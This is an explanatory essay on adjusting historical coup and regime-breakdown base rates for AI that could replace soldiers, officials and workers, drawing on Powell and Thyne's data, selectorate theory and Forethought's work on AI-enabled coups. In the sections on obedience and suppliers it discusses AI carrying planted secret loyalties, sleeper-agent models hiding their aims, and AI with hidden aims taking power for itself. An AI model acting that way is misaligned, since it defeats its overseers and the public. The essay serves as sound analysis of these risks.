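# Adjusting historical coup and regime-survival rates for AI that replaces soldiers, officials and workers

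## Coups, lasting rule and what a base rate is

A coup d'état is an illegal attempt by soldiers, officials or other state insiders to remove the person who governs. Political scientists have compiled lists of these attempts since the end of the Second World War, and these lists are a starting point for estimating how likely a coup is in a given country and year. In every case on the lists, rulers needed many soldiers to obey orders, officials to run the administration and workers to keep the economy going. Artificial intelligence may some day do that work instead. A small group could then perhaps take power more easily or hold it for longer, and the historical rates would be misleading unless adjusted.

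### Taking power, keeping it and losing it

A *seizure* is the illegal or unconstitutional taking of supreme power in a state. The term is wider than "coup" because it also covers rebels who march on the capital from outside the government and leaders who abolish the limits on their own office. General Abdourahamane Tiani carried out a seizure in Niger in July 2023 by overthrowing the elected president. On 29 August 2026, soldiers mutinied against him and attacked a key airbase. The army retook it the next day while the Presidential Guard rallied to Tiani (Reuters, *Niger says it regains control of airbase after soldiers mutiny*, 2026).

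In a *self-coup*, also called an "executive coup" or *autogolpe*, a leader already in office removes the remaining checks on his power. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might help people take power, called Venezuela the best example in his interview with Daniel Filan, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Venezuela had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades, but by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian. In a typical self-coup, the leader fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists and passes laws that move powers to his own office. This process has no obvious date, which makes self-coups hard to count.

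*Entrenchment* is when a ruler or regime keeps power for a long time after seizing it. Rafael Trujillo took power in the Dominican Republic in 1930 and kept it until assassins shot him in 1961. The Soviet officials who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 held power for only three days.

A *breakdown* is the end of a regime, which is different from the replacement of its leader. The officers who took over Argentina in 1976 changed their president more than once, and in 1981 General Galtieri pushed out General Viola. The military regime continued until 1983, when it broke down and an elected civilian took office. Counting fallen leaders therefore gives a different total from counting fallen regimes, which matters for any claim about how long dictatorships last.

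### What the historical record contains

Powell and Thyne (2011) published a widely used list of coup attempts in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*. They merged fourteen earlier lists, checked the doubtful entries against newspaper archives, and kept an event only if members of the military or another part of the state apparatus made a visible, illegal attempt to unseat the chief executive. Plots and rumours did not count, and an attempt could qualify without any deaths. Powell and Thyne call an attempt successful if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days, a threshold they describe as somewhat arbitrary.

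Under these rules, Powell and Thyne rejected many events that other scholars had listed as coups. Of these, 167 involved no open move to take control, 153 were insurgent fighting, 52 were self-coups and 43 were popular protests. The rules also exclude mutinies that do not target the chief executive, such as a revolt of Nepalese police over poor food rations.

This leaves 457 attempts in 94 countries between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded and 230 failed. Attempts were most frequent in the mid-1960s and have declined since, with smaller bursts in the mid-1970s and early 1990s. Citing Powell and Thyne, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) gives a total of more than 490 attempts since 1950. Zhu Qi's thesis *Leadership Transitions and Survival* counts 245 removals of leaders by coup between 1950 and 2024 in the same dataset, so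 the share of successes is still about one half. These totals may change, as Powell and Thyne tentatively entered the August 2026 attack in Niger as a coup attempt on their data page and announced substantial revisions to come. Coups in rich democracies are very rare. Only 12 of the 457 attempts were in Europe, and 4 of those succeeded. Since Europe in those decades included Franco's Spain and the Soviet bloc, the number in settled democracies is presumably even smaller.

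Other scholars define coups differently and get different numbers. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, lists 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026: 472 realised coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. The success rate is 54% if conspiracies are left out and 41% if they are counted as failed coups.

### From a count to an annual rate

A *base rate* is how often an event has happened in a chosen set of past cases, called the *reference class*. The natural unit for coups is the country-year, meaning one country observed for one year, so ten countries over thirty years make 300 country-years. If the reference class is every country since 1950, it contains a little over 12,000 country-years. There were roughly 490 coup attempts in that period, of which 245 succeeded, so the base rates are about four attempts and two successes per hundred country-years.

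The second figure can also serve as a rough *hazard*, which is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. On this average, a government in power on 1 January has about a 2% chance of being removed by a coup that year. The condition that the event has not happened yet hardly matters for coups, since a country can have one after another, but it matters a lot for breakdowns. The Argentine military regime that fell in 1983 could not fall again in 1984, so a careful count stops adding its years to the denominator once it is gone. Finding the chance over a decade from an annual hazard takes a further calculation.

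Nearly all of the difficulty in estimating a base rate is in choosing the reference class. Bolivia had 23 coup attempts between 1950 and 1984, roughly two every three years, while Mexico had none under its long-ruling party. A worldwide average of 4% describes neither country. For a question about wealthy democracies, Europe is a closer match than the world, though still a loose one. About 33 European states (a rough figure, for illustration only) over the 61 years from 1950 to 2010 give some 2,000 country-years. The attempt rate is then about 0.6% a year and the success rate about 0.2%, a tenth of the worldwide rate of successful coups. The success rate is based on only four coups, so one more or fewer would change it by a quarter.

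The base rate also depends on what counts as a coup. Using the Cline Center's 472 realised coups instead of Powell and Thyne's 245 successes nearly doubles the worldwide rate. When two forecasters disagree about how much AI will raise the risk of a coup, it helps to check first whether they started from the same base rate.

### Attempts, successes and the coups that nobody tried

The annual rate of successful coups is the product of two quantities:

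rate of successful coups = rate of attempts × share of attempts that succeed

With the worldwide figures, an attempt rate of about 4% times a success share of about 50% gives a successful coup rate of about 2%. The attempt rate depends on how many people want power, can organise to take it, and think the attempt is worth the danger. The success share depends on what happens once they act. In Senegal in 1962, Prime Minister Mamadou Dia attempted a coup and failed because he could not win enough support in the military, so his case counts as an attempt but not as a success.

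The share of coup attempts that succeed is easy to misread, because plotters choose when to act. Suppose a coup's leader gains B if it succeeds and loses C if it fails, where C may mean prison, exile or death. If his chance of success is p, the attempt is worthwhile only when pB > (1 − p)C, that is, when p > C/(B + C). If B and C are about equal, he should act only when his chances are better than even. A recorded success share of about one half fits this account reasonably well but does not prove it. Plotters misjudge their chances, and some act because they expect to lose everything anyway. Idi Amin overthrew President Obote of Uganda in 1971 when Obote was about to take away his command.

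If the story is even partly right, the coups on record are a selected group, and "half of all coups succeed" does not mean that a random conspiracy has an even chance. Suppose, as an invented example, that a hundred groups of officers consider a coup in some year. Ten of them would have a 60% chance of winning and the other ninety a 5% chance. Only the ten act, and about six win. The record then shows ten attempts and a 60% success share, although the average chance across all hundred groups was about 10%. If a new technology gave the ninety weak groups a 60% chance too, all hundred would act and about sixty would win. There would be ten times as many successful coups, but the success share would still be about 60%.

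If AI makes coups easier, a rise in the share of attempts that succeed can at most double the rate of successful coups, because that share starts at one half. Any larger increase has to come from more attempts, by people who today look at their chances and decide not to try.

Those people never enter the data. Powell and Thyne deliberately leave out plots and rumours, with good reason, because newspapers miss many plots and governments invent others as a pretext for repression. In October 2000, the Haitian government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged plot, and nobody can establish whether they would have tried anything. A plot that officers discuss and then abandon leaves even less evidence. Mexico's empty record is therefore ambiguous. It could mean that no officer wanted to take over, or that some did but knew their troops would not follow. The difference matters to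 a forecaster because a technology that removed the need for troops could greatly raise the risk of a coup, but only in the second case.

There is some evidence that rulers can deter coups. Powell's doctoral dissertation found that coup-proofing, the deliberate steps rulers take to prevent coups, does prevent them. A separate study, *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* (Powell 2012), distinguished two kinds of coup-proofing. A ruler can set up rival armed forces that watch each other, which makes it harder for officers to coordinate a plot. Or he can keep the army happy with money and equipment, which makes officers less willing to rebel but more capable if they do. Generous funding could thus lower the rate of coup attempts while raising the share that succeed, so looking at either number alone would give a wrong idea of how safe that ruler is.

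### Which AI, and which rates

These numbers could change if an AI system, or a large collection of systems, could do the work of soldiers, officials and workers. According to *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, the systems would need to surpass the best human experts in weapons development, strategic planning, public administration, persuasion and cyber offence, and control robots able to replace human soldiers and manual labourers completely. No such systems exist today. The report put the necessary capabilities far beyond those of AI in April 2025, and some of its routes to a coup would also require governments and armies to use the systems. Researchers disagree about whether and when AI will reach that level, but many of them, along with many industry leaders, think it plausible within five or ten years.

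Forethought names three groups as the most likely to stage a coup with such AI: military officials, heads of state, and the leaders of the companies or projects that build the most advanced systems. The best-known base rate, which uses Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup, covers only the first group. A general who uses robot soldiers against his president fits the definition well. A president who uses them against the courts and the legislature has carried out a self-coup, which Powell and Thyne exclude. The head of an AI company is outside the state apparatus, so a seizure of power with his own systems would not count either.

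The choice of base rate matters most in the countries where coups are rarest. Davidson told Filan that mature democracies have resisted military coups well but have recently done much worse against executive coups. He gave Hungary as an example of a country where the government has been gradually removing the checks on itself. A rate based on the four successful European coups is therefore probably too low a starting point for estimating the risk that an elected leader takes full control of a wealthy democracy. There is no historical record of takeovers by company executives, so any estimate of that risk has to come from argument.

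AI that can replace the people rulers depend on might change how often power is seized. It might also change how often regimes break down, so that a new regime lasts longer than its predecessors did. These two effects need separate estimates. Each can be expressed simply as a *hazard multiplier*, a factor that raises or lowers the historical hazard to allow for AI. To take invented values, a multiplier of 5 would raise the European figure of 0.2% to 1% a year, and a multiplier of one half on a regime's breakdown hazard would double its expected survival time.

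The rate at which people seize power and the rate at which they keep it need not move together. A conspirator who stole control of a state's military robots might capture the capital in a night and still be unable to govern the country a month later. The seizure rate could also fall for one kind of plotter while rising for another. If a president's machines obeyed only him, his generals would find it very hard to overthrow him, but he could dispense with parliament much more easily.

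## The argument that AI could end rulers' dependence on people

A historical rate is a fair guide to the future only while the causes behind it stay in place. People who want to adjust the rates of coups and regime breakdown for AI think that one of those causes, the ruler's need for other people, may disappear. Their argument has five steps:

1. Every ruler so far has needed many people to cooperate with him, chiefly soldiers, officials and workers.
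2. Because of that need, many seizures of power failed and many regimes decayed.
3. AI could do the work of those people.
4. The AI would obey the ruler.
5. The historical rates of seizure and breakdown therefore need changing before anyone applies them to a world with such AI.

The first two steps together describe the *dependence mechanism*, in which a ruler's need for human cooperation blocks seizures of power and wears down regimes. The first step could be true even if the second were false. Suppose soldiers served anyone who paid them. Every ruler would need soldiers, but no ruler who could pay would fall for lack of them, and replacing them with machines would save their wages but change little else. This need matters only if people sometimes withhold their cooperation, and only the history of failed coups and fallen regimes can show how often they have.

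Steps 3 and 4 have to hold for the same systems at the same time. Suppose a forecaster sees a 60% chance that AI can do the work by some date, and a 50% chance that it obeys the ruler if it can. The argument then has a 30% chance of applying. Even if it applies, the five steps don't establish how much to change the rates, or whether to raise or lower them for a given kind of plotter.

### The need for people, from La Boétie to selectorate theory

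Around 1548, La Boétie, a French student of about eighteen, asked in *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* why a million people would serve one man. He pointed out that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, like anybody else, and that his subjects lend him the eyes that spy on them and the arms that beat them. He argued that they don't need to attack the tyrant, because if they stop supporting him, he will fall like a colossus that has lost its pedestal.

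Later in the essay La Boétie gives a different account. He says that guards and weapons are mostly for show, and that five or six people who have the tyrant's ear keep him in power. Those six have six hundred who profit under them, the six hundred have six thousand whom they put in charge of provinces and finances, and so on down to a very large number of people with some small stake in the tyranny. Mass refusal would bring down a tyrant who depended on everybody, but what the peasants think matters much less if he depends on a chain of accomplices. Machines that did the work of the millions would therefore make strikes and disobedience less dangerous to a ruler, but he would still have to keep his five or six happy unless he had machines that he trusted as ministers.

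La Boétie also described rulers who tried to get around this problem. Following the Greek historian Xenophon, he says that bad kings hire foreign soldiers because they dare not arm the people they have wronged. But these kings still depended on people, and armed men close to a ruler are a danger to him. La Boétie estimated that more Roman emperors were killed by their own archers than were saved by their guards.

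The Scottish philosopher David Hume reached a similar view two centuries later in *Of the First Principles of Government*. He argued that force is always on the side of the governed, so rulers have "nothing to support them but opinion", meaning people's belief that the government is useful to them or has a right to rule. He thought this was true even of military despots. A sultan of Egypt might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead the Mamluks, the soldiers he relied on, by their opinion, and a Roman emperor had to do the same with his Praetorian guard. Hume thought that fear also depends on opinion. A tyrant can do little by his own strength, so people fear him because they expect others to carry out his orders.

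Hume's argument starts from the fact that the governed hold the force, because they are many and nobody is much stronger than anybody else. This is true as long as force comes from human bodies. A ruler with an army of obedient machines could exert force widely without persuading anyone, and Hume's maxim would then apply only to periods when armies consisted of people. Advanced AI would therefore damage Hume's case more directly than any other author's, provided that the machines need no persuading either.

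In the twentieth century, Gene Sharp turned the idea into a theory of resistance in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*. He held that all rulers draw their power from sources that the population and its institutions make available and can withhold. *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power* lists six of these sources: authority, human resources, skills and knowledge, intangible factors such as ideology, material resources, and sanctions (the punishments a ruler can impose). It also explains his term "loci of power", which refers to the groups and places in a society where power resides. These can hold a ruler in check when they are numerous and widely spread.

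Of the sources of power on Sharp's list, capable machines could in principle supply labour, skills, material goods and punishments. They could not supply authority, which consists of other people's belief that the ruler has a right to command. The need for authority protects people only if the ruler still needs something else from them. A president who depends on voters, foreign lenders or army officers, for example, also needs them to accept his right to office.

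The most formal version is selectorate theory. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) defines the selectorate, S, as the people with an institutional say in choosing a leader, and the winning coalition, W, as the smallest set of people whose support the leader needs to stay in power. Leaders hand out private rewards when W is small, but concentrate on good public policy when it is large because they cannot afford to bribe everybody.

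According to the Independent Institute's review of *The Logic of Political Survival*, the theory's main book, supporters are less loyal when the coalition (W) is large relative to the selectorate (S), because a supporter who changes sides will probably find a place in the challenger's coalition too. As a simplification, suppose the challenger picks his supporters at random. If W is 100 and S is 10,000, a supporter who defects has a 1% chance of being picked, which gives him a strong reason to stay loyal. If S is only 200, his chance is 50%.

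Selectorate theory can predict how AI would affect a ruler's survival only if we specify what happens to both W and S. If AI cut the number of supporters needed by the ruler in the first example from a hundred to ten and left S unchanged, a defector's chance would fall to 0.1% and the ruler would be safer. But AI could shrink S as well. If only twenty people, say a few ministers and the engineers who run the systems, could make or unmake a ruler, and he needed ten of them, the chance would be 50%.

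The theory's evidence is also open to dispute. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, examined the claim that most of democracy's apparent effects are really effects of coalition size. They found that the statistical technique behind this claim suffers from omitted variable bias, meaning that it leaves out a relevant variable and wrongly attributes that variable's effect to the ones that remain. The theory's definitions are useful, but its published estimates are a poor basis for calculating how much longer a ruler would last if AI halved his coalition.

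### The modern form

80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* argues that anyone directing a very large undertaking has to convince its workers that it is good, or at least acceptable, and that an AI workforce would remove this need. Its examples are the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak to build the first atomic bombs, and Amazon, which needs 1.5 million people to run.

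The Forethought report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar applies this to coups and describes three dangers. Leaders could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. AI developers could build in a secret loyalty to themselves that would remain after a government bought the systems. A few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves, so that nobody else could match their planning or weapons research. Davidson told Filan that replacing human helpers matters even before a leader openly breaks the law, because a leader who relies on supporters has to offer them an ideology and plausible reasons for each move, which limits what he can try.

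One objection is that everyone else would have AI too. 80,000 Hours lists several ways in which AI might spread power out. Competition could give ordinary consumers better and better models, and AI could make governments more transparent or direct democracy easier. When Filan raised this objection, Davidson answered that access to AI doesn't help if someone else decides how the systems inside the state behave. A citizen with an excellent AI adviser would still have no control over the army's robots. This answer is convincing for a state that has already automated its army. Before that, opponents with good AI could do a lot to stop one person from automating the army on their own terms.

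Other authors think people could lose their influence over the state without anyone plotting to seize power. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they need human participation. As AI replaces that participation, institutions could gradually drift away from what people want. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare AI with oil. Governments that depend on oil revenue have less reason to invest in their citizens, and governments that depend on AI labour might behave the same way. 80,000 Hours points out that governments currently benefit from keeping people healthy and happy, because such people work better, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. Governments that depend on AI labour would lose that incentive.

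Research on revolutions gives this argument some theoretical support. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, model a leader who faces a revolutionary threat and can either suppress freedom of assembly and information or appease people with more public goods. His choice depends partly on where the government's revenue comes from, because a leader who relies on taxes loses much more revenue when repression ruins the economy than one who has another source of income.

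The two versions of the argument bear on different rates. Forethought describes events that could in principle be counted as seizures of power. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a country could change completely without adding an entry to Powell and Thyne's list of coups, and the change would show up in the data, if at all, as a regime that no longer breaks down.

### Different actors, different changes

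The table assumes steps 1 to 4 are true and gives the change they imply for each kind of event. The directions of change are judgements that draw on Forethought and on Davidson's conversation with Filan.

| Event | Whose cooperation limits it today | What obedient AI would change | Direction of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-coup by a sitting leader | Soldiers and officials who can refuse unlawful orders | He already commands the army and administration, so he can claim that their machines should answer to him | Up, probably by a large factor |
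| Seizure by officers | Troops who must follow, and other units that must stand aside | Officers gain if the machines take orders from them, and lose their troops if the machines answer only to the head of state | Up or down |
| Seizure by an AI company's head | Soldiers, whom companies do not command | A firm that builds the state's machines might control them in secret, or become stronger than the state | Up from a record with no clear cases |
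| Popular uprising that topples the ruler | Workers who can strike, and soldiers unwilling to act against crowds | Strikes cost the ruler less, and machines do not sympathise with protesters | Down |
| Breakdown of a regime once installed | Allies, officials and workers whose support can lapse | The ruler can replace each group in turn | Down, unless he loses control of the AI |

The sitting leader comes first because he can act openly. Davidson's example is a president who argues that military AI should follow the commander-in-chief because military equipment has never checked whether its orders are legal. People would object, but he would be speaking as the actual commander-in-chief. Davidson thinks the risk is very large in autocracies such as China and Russia, because their leaders are already at least halfway to total control. Where the courts and legislature are already powerless, though,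 the same event looks more like the entrenchment of an existing regime than a new seizure of power, and a forecaster should count it only once.

The head of an AI company has easier access to the best systems, but his task afterwards is much harder because he has to keep their loyalty to him hidden, possibly for years. Davidson notes that someone could invent a better test for hidden loyalties five years later, run it on a stored copy of the model and expose him. Armies would also use hundreds of specialised systems, with outside contractors checking many of them, and Davidson doubts that one company could be sure of controlling them all.

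A hazard multiplier also can't account for company coups, because their base rate is zero and any multiple of zero is zero. A forecaster has to add the chance of a company coup as a separate term. As a hypothetical example, suppose a country's yearly chance of a successful seizure by officers is 0.2% and that of a self-coup is 0.3%, and that AI halves the first and quadruples the second. The total rises from 0.5% to 1.3%, and adding 0.1% for company heads makes it 1.4%. Multiplying the original total by 2.8 would give the same result, but it would hide the fall in the risk from officers.

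As an example of a regime already in power, Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually handed power back because so many parts of society were unhappy with how it ran the country. Soldiers belong to the society they govern, and a country runs badly when most people do not want to help. A government like that might have stayed in power if AI could have run the ministries, ports and farms.

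### Would the AI obey?

Every entry in the table depends on the fourth step, which present AI supports only weakly. Davidson told Filan that today's systems are not very reliable and have somewhat haphazard personalities. Forethought adds that developers still struggle to make AI robust against people who try to manipulate it.

This should worry a would-be dictator, because seizing power largely means giving unusual orders, and he could not be sure how such machines would respond to them. If he had dismissed most of his human staff, there would also be fewer people to notice that something was wrong. Davidson accepts that a president who knew his AI had its own aims would be unwise to give it an army.

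An unreliable machine would not necessarily refuse orders, though. Forethought notes that military AI today follows instructions and leaves questions of law to its human operators, so it would not refuse an order for being illegal. But a ruler could not count on a system to stop where he wanted, and an attack on the wrong target could bring him down.

A ruler's machines might also end up obeying somebody else. Forethought warns that if one project's AI designs most of an army's systems, those systems may share weaknesses, and an intruder with much better AI could disable some of them and take over others. Rival forces that watch each other would then protect the ruler much less than they do now.

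Copies of one system also tend to fail together. If 1,000 soldiers each have a 10% chance of refusing an order and each decides alone, about 100 will refuse, and the commander can rely on having close to 900. But 1,000 copies of a single AI system with the same 10% chance may well all comply or all refuse, which would give the commander a 90% chance of a complete army and a 10% chance of none. The contrast is less sharp with real soldiers because they influence each other, but a commander can talk to wavering soldiers one at a time.

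Filan suggested to Davidson that the risk might put a plotter off, since a company head who knew that AI could hide its loyalties would have to wonder whether it was hiding some from him. Filan supposed that the company head might be 95% sure it was not. By the same reasoning as for any other coup attempt, he should then hold back only if the loss from failure would be more than 19 times the gain from success. A rich executive with a comfortable life might have that much to lose, but a president who expects to go to prison when he leaves office is less likely to.

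Davidson disagreed. He said a company that had decided to sell a system had already accepted the risk that it was disloyal, and training it to favour the boss should not make that risk much worse. Filan replied that a plotter would also need to spread his system further and faster than he otherwise would. Davidson conceded that fear of misalignment (AI pursuing aims its makers did not intend) would deter some people from doing so.

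A plotter needs only to trust the machines to attempt a coup. Forethought points out that a coup using AI with hidden aims might well succeed until the AI took power for itself. Seizure rates could therefore rise even if step 4 is false, as long as enough people believe it. Entrenchment, however, requires the machines to actually obey, year after year. If a regime ran a constant 2% risk each year of losing control of its AI (an invented figure), its chance of keeping control for 50 years would be about 36%, and its chance of surviving that long would be lower because it could also fall in other ways.

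Control over AI may improve, however. Companies have strong commercial reasons to fix the problem, since few customers will trust important work to a model that exceeds its authority. If the 2% annual risk halved every ten years, the chance of getting through 50 years would rise from 36% to about 68%. AI should also be compared with human followers, who have a bad record of their own, as La Boétie's archers show. Developers can test an AI system thousands of times before they rely on it, whereas a ruler cannot rehearse his guards' reaction to an unlawful order without giving himself away. But tests can mislead, and Forethought cites demonstrations of "sleeper agents", models that hide their real aims until they can act on them.

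The unreliability of present systems therefore counts against step 4 today, but much less against it for, say, 2035. AI's obedience is neither certain, as some statements of the argument assume, nor ruled out. If AI becomes able to run an army before anybody can control it reliably, careful rulers will wait, but reckless rulers or those at war may not.

### Obeying the law, and depending on suppliers

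Even perfectly controllable AI does not have to obey a ruler. Forethought proposes that developers train AI systems to follow the law, that no single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup, and that an army should buy from several independent suppliers. These rules would in effect recreate the power to refuse that soldiers and officials have now.

Law-abiding AI systems would work better against some plotters than others. An officer who seizes power or a company head who plants a secret loyalty has clearly broken the law, and such a system could refuse to help. A self-coup is harder to stop because much of it proceeds through laws passed by a captive legislature and rulings from friendly judges. Davidson was not confident that the letter of American law would forbid a robot army that obeyed only the president, although he thought the spirit of the Constitution plainly would.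 He suggested that an AI facing a disputed order could predict how the Supreme Court's judges would rule if they were acting in good faith. Somebody would have to settle in advance what "good faith" means.

Filan raised the opposite worry, that AI might follow the law too well. The United States exists because some British subjects broke British law, and an automated army that enforced that law without exception would have made independence impossible. Davidson agreed that a naive design could lock in too much. Strictly law-abiding AI would therefore lower both the coup rate and the chance that people ever remove a lawful dictatorship by force.

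A ruler who replaces people with AI comes to depend on the people who train the systems, house the computers, repair the machines and supply updates. Forethought notes that a government cannot unilaterally change the terms of service of the AI it buys, so a supplier can write limits into the contract. A supplier that hides a loyalty in its product could do him far more harm. In selectorate theory's terms, he has exchanged a winning coalition of thousands, most of whom he could replace one at a time, for a handful of firms and engineers whom he may not be able to replace at all.

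A ruler could take over the companies that supply his AI, but he would then have to trust whoever ran them for him. Or he could buy from rival companies and use one's system to check another's, which Davidson recommends as a safeguard against coups by companies. Davidson describes one arrangement in which one firm's AI controls a robot and another firm's AI can switch it off. This could protect the public from the ruler or only the ruler from his suppliers, depending on who gives the second AI its orders.

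## Why past attempts to seize power failed

A failed seizure of power is evidence for the dependence mechanism only if somebody refused to cooperate, the refusal blocked something the plotters needed, and the plotters would probably have won otherwise. The last condition is hard to check because failed plots usually had several problems.

The clearest examples of refusal include Berlin in 1920, Algiers in 1961, Moscow in 1991 and Seoul in 2024. We can learn from these cases how refusal works, but not how often it decides the outcome, because they were chosen for having refusals.

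### Berlin, 1920: officials and a general strike

At the end of February 1920, Germany's defence minister, Gustav Noske, ordered two Freikorps brigades (volunteer units, largely of former soldiers) to disband. General Walther von Lüttwitz, who commanded the regular troops around Berlin, objected. On 13 March, one of the brigades, with 5,000 to 6,000 men, marched into Berlin on his orders. Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist civil servant, declared himself chancellor.

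Commanders' refusal to fight the rebels helped the plotters at first. A few hours before the brigade arrived, Noske asked his senior commanders to defend the government buildings, and all but two refused to order their troops to fire on the rebels. Some said the men would not understand such an order, and others thought the regular units would lose. The government fled, and Kapp's men moved into the chancellery without a fight. Soldiers' freedom to refuse orders therefore does not always protect against coups, since they can also refuse to stop one.

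As the Social Democratic ministers left Berlin, they called a general strike. Up to 12 million workers joined it, and the city lost its gas, water and electricity. Most civil servants would not work for Kapp, and several well-known conservatives declined posts in his government. Military units in the capital could reach each other only by courier. Kapp's government threatened strikers with the death penalty, but they stayed out, and the putsch collapsed on 17 March.

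Other problems also contributed to the putsch's failure. Lüttwitz had brought Kapp's circle into the plot only two days before the march, so they had prepared almost nothing. Four centre-right parties bargained with the plotters and offered them an amnesty and new elections, and Lüttwitz gave up only after his commanders deserted him. But without the strike, the plotters would probably have had no reason to bargain, as most of the army was either on their side or waiting. Kapp took the capital, but he could not govern because workers and officials refused to cooperate. AI might prevent this kind of failure if it could run power stations and ministries while their staff stayed at home.

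### Algiers, 1961: conscripts

On the night of 21 April 1961, paratroopers and Foreign Legion soldiers seized Algiers for four retired French generals who wanted to stop President de Gaulle from negotiating Algeria's independence. The rebels had some of the best troops in the French army, but most soldiers in Algeria were conscripts.

De Gaulle spoke on radio and television on 23 April and forbade every soldier to carry out the generals' orders. Conscripts heard him on their transistor radios, and many then refused to follow rebel officers. Some disabled vehicles and communications. Aircrews flew transport planes back to France, out of the rebels' reach. Maurice Challe, the leading general, surrendered within five days of the takeover.

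The conscripts' refusal kept the generals from holding Algeria, and the loss of the planes removed any real threat to Paris. The generals had other weaknesses. Many senior commanders never committed themselves, and Challe would not arm the European settlers, his most willing supporters. French voters had also backed de Gaulle's Algerian policy by about three to one in a referendum that January. Still, this is the best of the four cases for the claim that ordinary soldiers can defeat a coup, and a more automated army would need fewer people for the kind of work the conscripts did.

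A conscript who heard the broadcast knew that the others had heard it too, so he could expect some of them to join him if he disobeyed.

### Moscow, 1991: units that would not act

In August 1991, a committee that included the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB security service detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. The committee failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, who gathered his supporters at the parliament building. The committee's troops never attacked the building.

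*The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) retells the account of this case in political scientist Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014). The committee had far more force than Yeltsin's side, but Yeltsin's people spread the story that the plotters were feeble old men without support and that soldiers were leaving them in great numbers. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would not obey and cancelled the attack at the last moment.

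Officers of the KGB's special forces later said they had been unwilling to storm the building, so some of the refusal was real. But the committee never fully tested it. The expectation that forces would refuse was enough to stop the assault, and Yeltsin's side had partly manufactured that expectation.

The August 1991 Soviet coup failed even though most of the high command supported it. Beth Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, writes that all the high-level officers did, which slightly overstates their support because the head of the air force, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, opposed the coup. Committee members who completely trusted machines to carry out their orders would not have doubted that they would be obeyed. Convincing rumours of tampering, however, might have made them hesitate much as the real plotters did.

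### Seoul, 2024: slow compliance and a quick vote

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law late in the evening of 3 December 2024, and the military decree that followed banned all political activity, including the National Assembly's. This was an attempted self-coup, since a sitting president tried to suspend the body that could check him. The constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of all the Assembly's members demand it. About two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 of the 300 members had got into the chamber, some by climbing the fence, and all voted to end martial law, which Yoon agreed to do before dawn.

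Few soldiers or police openly disobeyed, but many carried out their orders slowly and without much force. One colonel testified that he held back clearance for the special forces' helicopters because nobody would tell him what the flight was for. The special forces' commander testified that Yoon ordered him to drag the lawmakers out and that he did not do it. Yoon denied giving that order. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it credited both the resistance of citizens and the half-hearted conduct of soldiers and police with giving the Assembly time to vote.

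The delay mattered because the Assembly needed little time. If the soldiers had come an hour earlier and used force, they could probably have prevented the vote. But the delay would not have been enough to defeat Yoon without a clear legal way to end martial law. Assembly staff also barricaded the doors, crowds gathered outside, and the leader of Yoon's own party opposed him at once. Machines that carried out orders promptly would have removed only one of these obstacles, though perhaps the one that mattered most that night. It is much less clear whether Yoon could then have governed the country.

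### Officers who join the expected winner

Singh's evidence from Ghana points the other way. His book draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and on data about 471 attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2000. Orbach reports that most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with the side they took. They chose the side more likely to win, partly out of self-interest and partly because they felt responsible for their soldiers. Rabinowitz adds that they did not want to sacrifice their men to a lost cause or fight their own army.

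Singh thinks a coup is a coordination game, which he defines as a situation where "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). He concludes that it is misleading to see a coup, as is common, as a battle that the stronger or more skilful side wins or as a kind of election in which officers vote for the side they agree with.

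An officer's choice in a coup can be modelled as a standard game called the "battle of the sexes", in which two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainments, and each would rather go to the other's choice than go alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the officer values being on the winning side at 10 if he likes that side and at 6 if he doesn't, and being on the losing side at 0. Let q be the coup's chance of winning, as he sees it. An officer who dislikes the coup will still join it if 6q > 10(1 − q), or q above 62.5%. An officer who likes the coup will stay loyal to the government if q is below 37.5%. His political beliefs determine which side he joins only when q is between these two values.

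A small force can therefore win if it convinces the rest of the army that it has already won. Davidson explained to Filan that even a large majority that privately supports the government may do nothing, because its members don't know that the others feel the same way and asking is dangerous. Kapp's brigade took Berlin in roughly this way, although the regular army had numbered about 350,000 a year earlier.

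The rank of the plotters seems to matter a great deal. In *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021) distinguished coups by officers in the political elite, such as defence ministers and chiefs of staff, from coups by "combat officers" outside it. Among 477 attempts between 1950 and 2017, elite officers succeeded in 76.4% and combat officers in 29%. Albrecht and his co-authors read this as support for Singh, since a chief of staff can more easily make a coup's success look certain.

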